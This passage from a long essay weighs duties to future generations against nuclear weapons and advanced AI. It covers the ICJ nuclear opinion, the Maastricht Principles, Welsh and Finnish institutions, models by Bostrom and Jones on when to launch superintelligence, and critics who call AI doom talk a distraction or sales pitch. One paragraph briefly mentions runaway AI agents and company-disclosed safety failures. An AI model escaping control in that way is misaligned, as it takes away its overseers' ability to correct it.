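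The judges also said that the environment represents the health of human beings, "including generations unborn", in a statement quoted by PNND (2026), a network of parliamentarians who work for disarmament. But the judges did not think that environmental treaties were meant to take away a state's right to defend itself. They treated damage to the environment as one factor in deciding whether an attack was necessary and proportionate.

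The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) shows how divided the court was. By eleven votes to three, the court found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in international law. It then split seven to seven on another finding, which passed on President Bedjaoui's casting vote. This finding held that using the weapons would generally break the rules of war, but that the court could not say whether this would be so "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" with a state's survival at stake. Three of the seven judges who voted against this finding had also rejected the finding that no comprehensive ban existed, so the tie did not divide the judges into supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons.

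*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, written by one of the three, has a separate heading for "Damage to future generations". The majority mentioned such damage as a fact about the weapons, but did not say that unborn people had rights that could outweigh a state's. This is difficult to reconcile with trusteeship, because if a country may fire nuclear weapons to save itself, one generation in one place may endanger everybody's descendants. The cautious wording also left later lawyers little to build on. According to *Environmental Disputes*, a scholarly chapter on the court's record, judicial caution has limited the court's ability to develop the principle of fairness between generations.

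The states that negotiated the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons explain their reasons in its preamble, where they warn that the consequences of nuclear weapons have grave implications for "the health of current and future generations". Under the articles that follow, members may not develop, possess, use or threaten to use the weapons, and must help victims and take steps to clean up contaminated land under their control. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the governments that created this risk for later generations have not accepted the duty to end it.

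### The Maastricht Principles

The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023), a legal text written by experts rather than governments, state that each generation "must act as trustees of the Earth". They put the burden of proof on those who want to carry out a dangerous activity, and make it heavier as the possible harm grows larger and harder to reverse. Under this rule, an AI company would have to show that its system was safe enough.

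The drafters list "developing or using weapons of mass destruction", including nuclear weapons, as a violation of later people's rights. They condemn that whole class of weapon, but a state that builds or uses AI systems commits a violation only if those systems "threaten the full enjoyment of human rights" by later people. Somebody therefore has to decide which AI systems are a threat. The drafters also condemn hazardous waste that the generation producing it cannot safely dispose of, which seems to cover plutonium. They do not name possession of existing warheads, though the list is open-ended.

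The Maastricht Principles reject giving future lives less value, and following that rule would be a large change for governments. The Principles call it discrimination to discount the effects of present conduct on future people. By that standard, the discounting in Shulman and Thornley's calculations would violate rights.

The Maastricht Principles have little legal force. No state has to obey them, though a judge might find them useful. Suárez Franco and Liebenberg, in *The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, trace the project to a group of lawyers from universities and civil society who began work in 2017. Maastricht University classes the result as an expert opinion and counts more than 75 endorsements by organisations, experts and scientists. The drafters claim both to clarify existing law and to develop it, and Coomans, speaking at Maastricht, described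 such work as "pushing the law further". Most of the same people later published a detailed defence, Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues' *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2025), which runs to about 250 pages.

### Governments and the Pope

Governments have made weaker promises. At a summit in September 2024, world leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* and pledged to safeguard future generations' "needs and interests". This wording is safer for governments than "rights", because nobody can sue over an interest that no law protects. The leaders don't name nuclear weapons or AI, but they promise to use "existing, new and emerging technologies" and to "mitigate the associated risks".

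The omission is less striking because the declaration is an annex to the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which covers both technologies elsewhere. The Pact opens with a warning about "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make", and it has separate passages on nuclear disarmament and another annex that deals with AI. Even so, when leaders wrote specifically about future generations, they left out the two technologies most often said to threaten them. They only took note of a proposal for a UN envoy for future generations, and agreed to review progress in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

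The declaration defines future generations as those that do not yet exist but *will* inherit the planet. The Maastricht Principles use almost the same words. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody after it would meet this definition. Read literally, these texts protect later people from inheriting a poisoned or tyrannical world, but do not cover people who would never be born because of extinction. A lawyer could still oppose extinction for the sake of the people it would kill, or those who would live before it.

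Pope Leo XIV used stronger words about AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical, or formal letter of Catholic teaching, which he signed on 15 May 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that this was 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to industrial labour. According to the speech presenting the encyclical, also published by the Holy See Press Office (2026), the letter's central conviction is that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed".

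The speech links this demand to autonomous weapons that people can barely control and to algorithms that use biased data to deny people healthcare or work, so disarming AI must mean more than keeping it out of armies. The speech also mentions parents and teachers who are "deeply concerned for the future of younger generations". Neither passage depends on a duty to the unborn, because the algorithms are already causing harm and the younger generations are children already alive.

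In *Laudato Si'* (2015), Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, called solidarity between generations a basic question of justice, because the world also belongs to those who will follow. At Hiroshima in 2019 he condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use. An encyclical can reach over a billion Catholics, which no expert opinion can, but it doesn't give anyone the power to inspect missile silos or data centres.

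### Wales's commissioner

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. They must set objectives that contribute to seven national goals and show that they have considered long-term effects. A Future Generations Commissioner, the official advocate for future generations, advises these bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation must publicly explain why, but the commissioner cannot fine it or overturn its decision.

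Supporters often cite the cancellation of a motorway around Newport in June 2019. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, had argued that the road would burden later generations. First Minister Mark Drakeford refused to build it, but gave its cost and environmental damage as his reasons. Howe may have influenced him, and the Act gave her a platform, but he might have made the same decision without either.

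The courts have shown little interest in enforcing the Act. When campaigners used it to challenge a school closure in 2019, a High Court judge refused them permission to proceed and described the duty as deliberately vague and aspirational. Because the duty was owed to a whole class of people, most of them unborn, the campaigners had no individual right to enforce.

The commissioner's office has treated new technology mainly as a question of work and fairness. *Inequality in a Future Wales*, its 2021 report with Public Health Wales, considered automation alongside climate change and an ageing population. The commissioner could object if a Welsh council used a careless AI system to allocate social care. But the British government controls defence, including nuclear weapons, and most of the law that would restrain an AI developer. The office was never designed to prevent a global catastrophe,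 and its record on roads and schools is weak evidence of whether a stronger office could.

### Finland's committee

Finland placed its institution, the Committee for the Future, inside parliament. The committee began in 1993 and became permanent in 2000, and its 17 members are ordinary MPs. Once each parliamentary term, the government presents a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It also studies new technologies, but it does not normally handle bills and cannot block them.

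It has paid attention to AI for years. In 2018 it published a study of 100 technologies that might transform society, many of which relied on AI. In 2021 it held a hearing where it questioned a language model, GPT-3, as if it were an expert witness. The hearing attracted attention and may have taught MPs something about the technology, but it did nothing to make AI safer.

There is little evidence that Finland's Committee for the Future has changed particular policies. Its influence probably comes through its members, some of whom go on to higher office. Jyrki Katainen, a former chair, became prime minister in 2011. When Finland joined NATO in 2023 and so came under the alliance's nuclear deterrent, the Foreign Affairs Committee led parliament's scrutiny. That was reasonable given its expertise in foreign policy, though the decision will obviously affect future generations.

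Giving an institution for future generations stronger powers does not guarantee that it will last. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and allowed it to request time to assess bills before a vote. Some members of parliament thought it interfered too much, and parliament did not renew it after its first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Future generations could not object, and any institution that represents them lasts only as long as current politicians tolerate it.

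### Guessing what the unborn would want

Critics' deeper objection to such offices is that a commissioner cannot consult people born in 2150, so she may present her own politics, such as opposition to a motorway, as their wishes. Those people also cannot remove her for misjudging them, as voters can remove an elected minister.

The present generation need not know much about later people to know some of what they will need. Whatever their religion or politics, they will almost certainly want clean water, bodies unharmed by radiation and the power to remove bad rulers. Similarly, a guardian who manages a baby's inheritance does not know whether she will become a doctor or a musician, but he knows not to spend the money on himself.

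This helps more with plutonium than with nuclear deterrence. No later person would want a leaking waste site. But two honest commissioners could disagree about whether people in 2150 would want today's governments to keep their warheads, since one might think disarmament would make war more likely. They could also disagree about whether later people would accept a small risk of extinction in exchange for much earlier cures for diseases. People alive today disagree about the facts and values involved, and a commissioner has no special knowledge that would settle these disputes.

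The Maastricht Principles propose guardians, ombudspersons and reserved seats in parliament, and point out that children and young people are closest in time to those who will come later. Young representatives would take a longer view of some risks, but they also have their own interests, which may conflict with those of future people. For example, a 15-year-old whose mother has cancer might want AI to cure it this decade, regardless of the risk to people born in 2150.

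An office with narrower tasks could avoid some of this guesswork. It could require a ministry or an AI company to publish its estimate of the long-term harm from a decision, name the people responsible for any dangerous material left behind, and explain how a later government could reverse the decision. Officials could check those answers without claiming to know what people in 2150 will want.

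## The view that delaying AI also harms people

If an AI company were told to publish the long-term harm its next system might do, it could reply that delaying the system would also do harm. If advanced AI would cure cancer in 2035, a ten-year delay would mean people kept dying of cancer until 2045. Their children might also be poorer than they would have been without the delay. People who oppose slowing AI think AI's critics treat waiting as harmless.

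This argument has no close equivalent for nuclear weapons. According to a summary of a lecture by the economist Charles Jones (Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance, 2023), AI is "fundamentally different from nuclear technology" because the risk of extinction comes with very large potential benefits. A government that cancels a new missile may weaken its defences, but it does not deprive patients of treatment.

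### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) warned that slowing AI at all would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He expected AI to reduce deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He also argued that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. On that view, a government that slows technology makes its citizens' descendants poorer. Andreessen thought the world's population could grow to 50 billion or more and that our descendants would live beyond Earth.

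It is more reasonable to say that delaying AI has victims than to call it murder, even though nobody can name the patients whom a cure would have reached in time. A drug regulator who insists on a trial may delay a medicine that would have saved people, but she is not a murderer, because the medicine might also have killed people and she is trying to find out whether it would. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI could end. Answering the second question requires some arithmetic.

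### A break-even calculation

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose a successful AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then allow 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. For people alive today, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 60 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk were 10 per cent, for example, the delay would have to reduce it to below about 9.3 per cent.

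If a trillion later lives also count, extinction would be a far greater loss, and the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay falls to about 0.006 percentage points. A delay that cut the risk from 10 to 9.99 per cent would be enough.

The first assumption is extreme. Somebody would have to test the cures, manufacture them and get them to rural clinics, and people would still drown or kill each other. If AI prevented only one death in ten, the threshold for living people would fall to 0.07 points.

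The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would kill children too. Suppose AI prevented every death but gave each person it saved only ten more years, while the average victim of extinction lost 40. If we count years of life instead of deaths, the threshold would be 0.18 points. If AI prevented only one death in ten, with the same gain per person, the threshold would be about 0.02 points. But if AI ended ageing, an 85-year-old would have nearly as much to gain as a child, and the threshold would return to about 0.7 points. The case for developing AI quickly is therefore much stronger if AI radically extends lives than if it only improves medicine.

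AI might also protect people from other catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war and engineered plagues together carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year and that AI would remove it. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by an extra 0.1 percentage points. That barely changes the threshold for someone who counts only living people, but raises it from 0.006 to 0.106 points for someone who also counts a trillion later lives. A longtermist's best reason to hurry would therefore be these other dangers rather than deaths from disease.

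### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses trillions of potential lives, because stars are burning energy that a spacefaring civilisation could use. He argued that the scale of this potential loss favours safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. By his calculation, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

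He added that people who care only about those already alive should put more weight on speed, because anyone now living would be dead long before such a delay ended. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out what this person-affecting view implies. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day.

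Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people can expect to live another (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit on *x* would be 33 per cent.

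The 97 per cent figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it is no guide to how much risk people should take if they can wait for a safer system. Bostrom therefore also calculates the best time to launch, assuming that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
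|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because very slow work achieves little during the wait and very fast work soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Under Bostrom's formula, people should launch superintelligence once the remaining risk that it kills everyone has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the formula puts the best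 launch date eight months away, when the risk is still between 18 and 19 per cent.

That result depends heavily on a simplification. Bostrom sets the death rate at one in 40 every year so that people live 40 more years on average, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year instead of the actual 60 million. Most people die when they are old, so fewer would die during a short delay than in the model. With today's death rate, the best wait under the same formula is between 11 and 12 years, with a launch at a risk of about 6 per cent. This overcorrects a little, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait would still be roughly a decade.

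Discounting also favours waiting, because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year lengthens Bostrom's eight-month wait to 2.6 years.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom supposes that safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. On that assumption, he often recommends developing the technology quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view.

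### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for higher incomes. In the simpler of two models, a society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by about 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The society should continue as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the lives put at risk.

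Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing that year is therefore an expected loss of 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10 per cent, so the first year of using it is worth the risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need of extra money. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and they should stop using the AI.

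How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, the society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make incomes 55 times as high but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a risk of 2 per cent.

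Jones then doubles the risk to 2 per cent a year. Even the first year's loss, 12 per cent of consumption, now exceeds its gain of 10 per cent, so the society should not use the AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody has a measurement to replace them. A small error in the risk figure could therefore change the best policy from 40 years of use to none.

In the second model, people face a single gamble on an AI that either kills everyone at once or raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Jones also considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich immediately, and one that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

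| How much each doubling of income adds | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones considers the lower two rows more plausible. In those rows even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. Longer life has no such limit in the model, so it can justify a far larger risk. The 10 to 20 per cent danger that Hinton guesses would be too high for an AI that only made people rich, but acceptable for one that also doubled their lifespans.

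If AI raised annual growth from 2 to 10 per cent for the next 70 years, people at the end of that period would be about 790 times as rich as people today. If AI arrived a year late, they would still be about 730 times as rich, and the difference would hardly matter to them. This weakens the claim that delay leaves descendants badly off.

Jones also tests what happens when people care more about the distant future. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. If it also lengthens life, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because every later generation gains the extra years. But this result assumes that a society that rejects AI can never adopt it later. If people could wait 20 years for a safer system, nearly all of those generations would still live longer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk can still fall.

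His model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, as do calculations based on the value of a statistical life. Anyone who values humanity's continuation should therefore accept less risk than his tables allow.

### Old, young and unborn

The 0.7-point threshold is an average, and the threshold would vary widely with age. An American aged 80 has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year, while a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a chance of about 0.07 per cent. If AI would give both of them the same very long life, the 80-year-old should accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by about five percentage points, whereas the 20-year-old should accept one that cut it by more than 0.07 points.

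Bostrom accepts that interests conflict in this way, and adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable should also want AI sooner. He argues that if governments give extra weight to the worst off, they should move faster. This is a serious challenge to healthy, well-paid people who call for a pause, since somebody dying of motor neurone disease can't wait ten years. The argument is less convincing for the poor, who would benefit only if someone shared the new medicine and wealth with them. Bostrom mostly leaves aside who would get what.

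Bostrom rejects the view that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and that the young should therefore come first. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He also thinks the effects of family affection might roughly cancel out, since grandparents may prefer to delay AI for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry it for their grandparents' sake.

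People not yet born have less reason to want AI soon, because they have no relatives it could save this decade. A woman born in 2100 could get the same cures from AI launched later, but a careless launch would affect her whole life. Her main reason to want AI sooner would be that it might prevent a nuclear war or a plague before she was born.

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, especially since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to them. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

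The comparison with surgery fails on consent. A patient with heart disease who agrees to an operation risks only her own life, whereas launching superintelligence would risk the lives of 8.2 billion people, most of them in no immediate danger. Defenders of speed can rightly reply that dying patients have not consented to a delay either. That is a reason to give those patients a vote, but not to let a company decide for everyone. American polls suggest that such a vote would currently favour slowing down.

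### Getting the benefits more safely

People may not need superintelligence to get many of these benefits. Researchers already use AI to study proteins and look for drugs, and a limit on the most powerful general systems could allow that work to continue. Many of the 60 million people who die each year have conditions that doctors know how to prevent or treat. Paying for clinics would save some of them without risking extinction. If safer methods could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, delaying it would lead to half as many deaths, and the break-even threshold would also halve.

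Bostrom's own reasoning supports this. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years without it, because most people now alive could still expect to be alive then. Supporters of speed can reply that nobody knows how to slow ageing that much without a far more capable AI. They may be right, but this is a reason to fund research on ageing as well as to hurry.

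### Whether a delay would reduce the risk

A delay that does not make AI safer only does harm. Bostrom lists many ways a delay could go wrong. A pause might come too early, before researchers have the systems they need to study, and make people less willing to pause again when it would help. A government might exempt its armed forces, so that the work continued in secret and focused more on weapons. Computer chips could improve during the pause, leading to a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and the institutions enforcing it might become oppressive.

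Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possibilities are. They count most heavily against long or badly enforced bans. A company that spent six months testing a finished system before release would avoid most of them.

Companies often say that they cannot stop because a less careful rival would go ahead anyway. Prospect calls this argument familiar, and it has some force. If a cautious laboratory leads a reckless one by four months and then pauses for a year, the reckless one will probably launch first, and the pause will have raised the risk without delaying anything.

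But this reply conflicts with the claim that a pause would cause deaths. If the rival would build the same AI four months later, patients would wait at most four months longer for their cures. If a company changes nothing by stopping alone, it can't also cause 60 million deaths by doing so. A pause could cause deaths on that scale only if everyone stopped, and then no rival would be left to go ahead.

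Every company can also make the same argument about the others, so they may all go faster than any of them thinks wise. Their leaders may also have personal reasons to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A 60-year-old laboratory head who expected AI to save his life might sincerely think the gamble worthwhile, but still be a poor judge of whether it was worthwhile for a four-year-old.

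Bostrom suggests that a leading company could pause development to do extra safety work and resume when a competitor caught up. He thinks current leads are only a few months, so the pause would be short. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks the two sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

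## The view that talk of future generations diverts attention

The two sides in the argument over delay agree that an AI catastrophe deserves a great deal of attention, but some critics don't. Émile Torres and other opponents of longtermism say that talk of people in the far future gives the rich an excuse to neglect people who are suffering now. Several writers on technology say that warnings of doom help AI companies by making their products seem powerful. At least one newspaper commentator complains that people alarmed by AI have stopped worrying about nuclear weapons. Any of these charges could be true without the others. For example, warnings could waste a parliament's time without helping AI companies sell anything. Warnings that do help sales could also still be correct.

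### Neglecting people who suffer now

Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, began publishing attacks on the movement in 2021. Torres's main complaint is that almost any harm to living people looks small next to a trillion future lives, so a wealthy donor can ignore hunger and feel virtuous about it. Torres has cited the doctoral thesis of the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Beckstead reasoned that workers in rich countries produce and invent more, and so do more to shape the future.

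Torres is right that someone who counts only long-run effects could rank living people by their economic output. But that ranking depends on a guess that the extra influence of people in rich countries does good over many centuries. A longtermist who thinks nobody can know this has no reason to accept the ranking.

*The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a New Republic review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, argues that money and talent are limited, so whatever goes to the distant future must come out of the present. The reviewer also objects to the people who decide where these resources go. Elon Musk called the book "a close match for my philosophy", and the reviewer thinks longtermism matters mainly because billionaires can use it to impose their politics on everyone else.

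Some of the review is unfair. The reviewer says longtermists would consider a peaceful, ecologically balanced Earth that lasted hundreds of millions of years as catastrophic as nuclear war. Bostrom's concern about unsettled galaxies might lead close to that conclusion, but Parfit's argument about the two wars requires only that our descendants live on Earth for as long as it is habitable.

Critics of AI warnings make a related complaint, that people worry about a speculative harm when AI is already doing visible harm. They make it even against Jacob Coxon, who feared deaths by the end of the decade and so was not putting far-off people ahead of the living. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball lists worthless material online, the theft of creative work, energy-hungry data centres, lost jobs and the growing power of AI companies. Ball quotes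 Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, who fears that governments distracted by a fantasy will "give up on the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that constant attention to the end of the world has made present harms worse. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in the paper *Big bang, low bar*, made a similar argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the complaint to poorer countries. It cites Kenya, where misinformation was disrupting public life before modern chatbots existed, and asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy people rank extinction as the most important risk.

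All these critics assume that attention to extinction comes at the expense of something else. Sometimes it does, because ministers have limited time for meetings. When the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter calling it a missed opportunity, because the workers and communities most affected by AI had so little part in it.

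A legislature can address both present harms and large-scale risks. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans practices such as social scoring and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Donors have limited budgets, but a donor who lost interest in preventing extinction might not redirect the money to present harms, and might give it to an art museum instead.

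### An experiment on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

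Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

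Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact. If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

| What participants rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
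| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Effect of reading about existential risk on average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons.*

The warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the first study, the warnings increased that concern. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely.

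The result that best supports the critics comes from the second study, in which people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would have less impact. After the correction, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). It may have been chance, because it did not recur in the larger third study and because the same readers also rated present harms as somewhat more likely.

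The experiments had limits that matter for this dispute. Participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas a newspaper reader in September 2026 saw such warnings for weeks. Hoes and Gilardi also asked directly about present harms, which reminded everyone of them, and distraction might be more of a problem without that reminder.

Above all, they measured concern, not how anyone spends money or political time. A voter might worry about biased hiring software as much as before even if her representative spent all his time on extinction risks. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI, but the main text of their article does not report the results.

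Some people have claimed more for the study than it can support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites it as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* make people less alert to present problems. The study is good evidence against a simple psychological version of the distraction claim, but it does not settle whether governments and donors neglect present harms.

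### Doom as a sales pitch

AI companies need investors to believe that they are building something extraordinarily powerful. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction helps to persuade them. He points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. He says the danger can be real and the warning can still work as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends that, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

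In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour uses the term "criti-hype" for this. Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined it for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour accepts that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger believe what they say. He also argues that fear has motivated companies to build AI, as well as helping them sell it. OpenAI's founders partly justified starting the company in 2015 by the danger of leaving AI to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

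Seymour also thinks the warnings rest on a confusion. Researchers say an AI has "goals" because this helps them predict its behaviour, but in his view a language model has no more inner purpose than a thermostat. He may be right, but this does less to remove the danger than he suggests, because something without desires, such as a heat-seeking missile, can still be dangerous.

Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* objects that the warnings would be terrible marketing. They have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, just when the companies are preparing to sell shares and need rapid growth to justify their valuations. The newsletter isn't defending the warnings, since it dismisses the 10 per cent estimates as guesswork. It also notes that speaking out can bring a former employee podcast appearances and book deals.

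The journalist Jonathan Cook rejects the marketing theory for similar reasons. He argues that the companies tried to keep their safety failures quiet, that they have lobbied against the laws such revelations make more likely, and that runaway agents seem to frighten investors more than impress them. The first claim is doubtful, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several of the incidents themselves. Cook suggests instead that company heads talk about caution out of self-interest, to avoid outside regulation and to stop worried researchers from leaving. This explanation fits Amodei's and Altman's public promises better than a plan to boost sales, though neither man's motives are easy to check.

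Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that talk of doom attracts ordinary customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and help for people starting businesses. Advertisers would presumably use fear of extinction if they thought it won customers. Talk of doom might still impress investors, but neither Serazio nor Seymour measures whether it does.

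A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it, as locksmiths profit from a real risk of burglary. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* is sceptical of the probability estimates, but also criticises left-leaning writers who reflexively call the warnings a scare tactic. Its author thinks that response fits too comfortably with what those writers already believe.

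The charge is more useful as advice about whom to trust. Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic, whereas the head of a company about to sell shares has much to gain from seeming powerful. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist quoted in Prospect, complains that journalists treat industry insiders as the experts and label everyone else "sceptics". Readers who share her concern can ask for evidence from people who earn nothing from AI's success, but they needn't assume that insiders are wrong.

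### Crowding out the nuclear danger

An op-ed in the Orlando Sentinel (2026) argues that a single post by an AI executive can produce front-page alarm and calls for restraint, while the modernisation of nuclear forces by Washington, Moscow and Beijing gets no comparable response. The writer calls the nuclear threat the most urgent unsolved problem the planet faces.

This shows at most that people neglect nuclear weapons, not that AI is the cause. The timing suggests other causes. The MacArthur Foundation, then one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear policy, announced in 2021 that it would end that funding, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In an April 2023 YouGov poll about threats to humanity, more Americans were still concerned about nuclear weapons than about AI.

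The charge may apply more strongly to donors who follow longtermist reasoning. The reviewer in The New Republic complains that MacAskill treats nuclear war as a setback that would not necessarily doom civilisation. Longtermists who share that view may move money from preventing nuclear war to AI, so for them the two causes do compete.

The Orlando Sentinel op-ed calls the proposed caution about AI warranted and asks for something similar for nuclear weapons, with independent evaluators present when governments revise their war plans. The idea of using evaluators comes from Amodei's proposal for AI companies. Nuclear-armed governments would probably refuse it, but in this case alarm about AI gave the writer a new argument about nuclear weapons.

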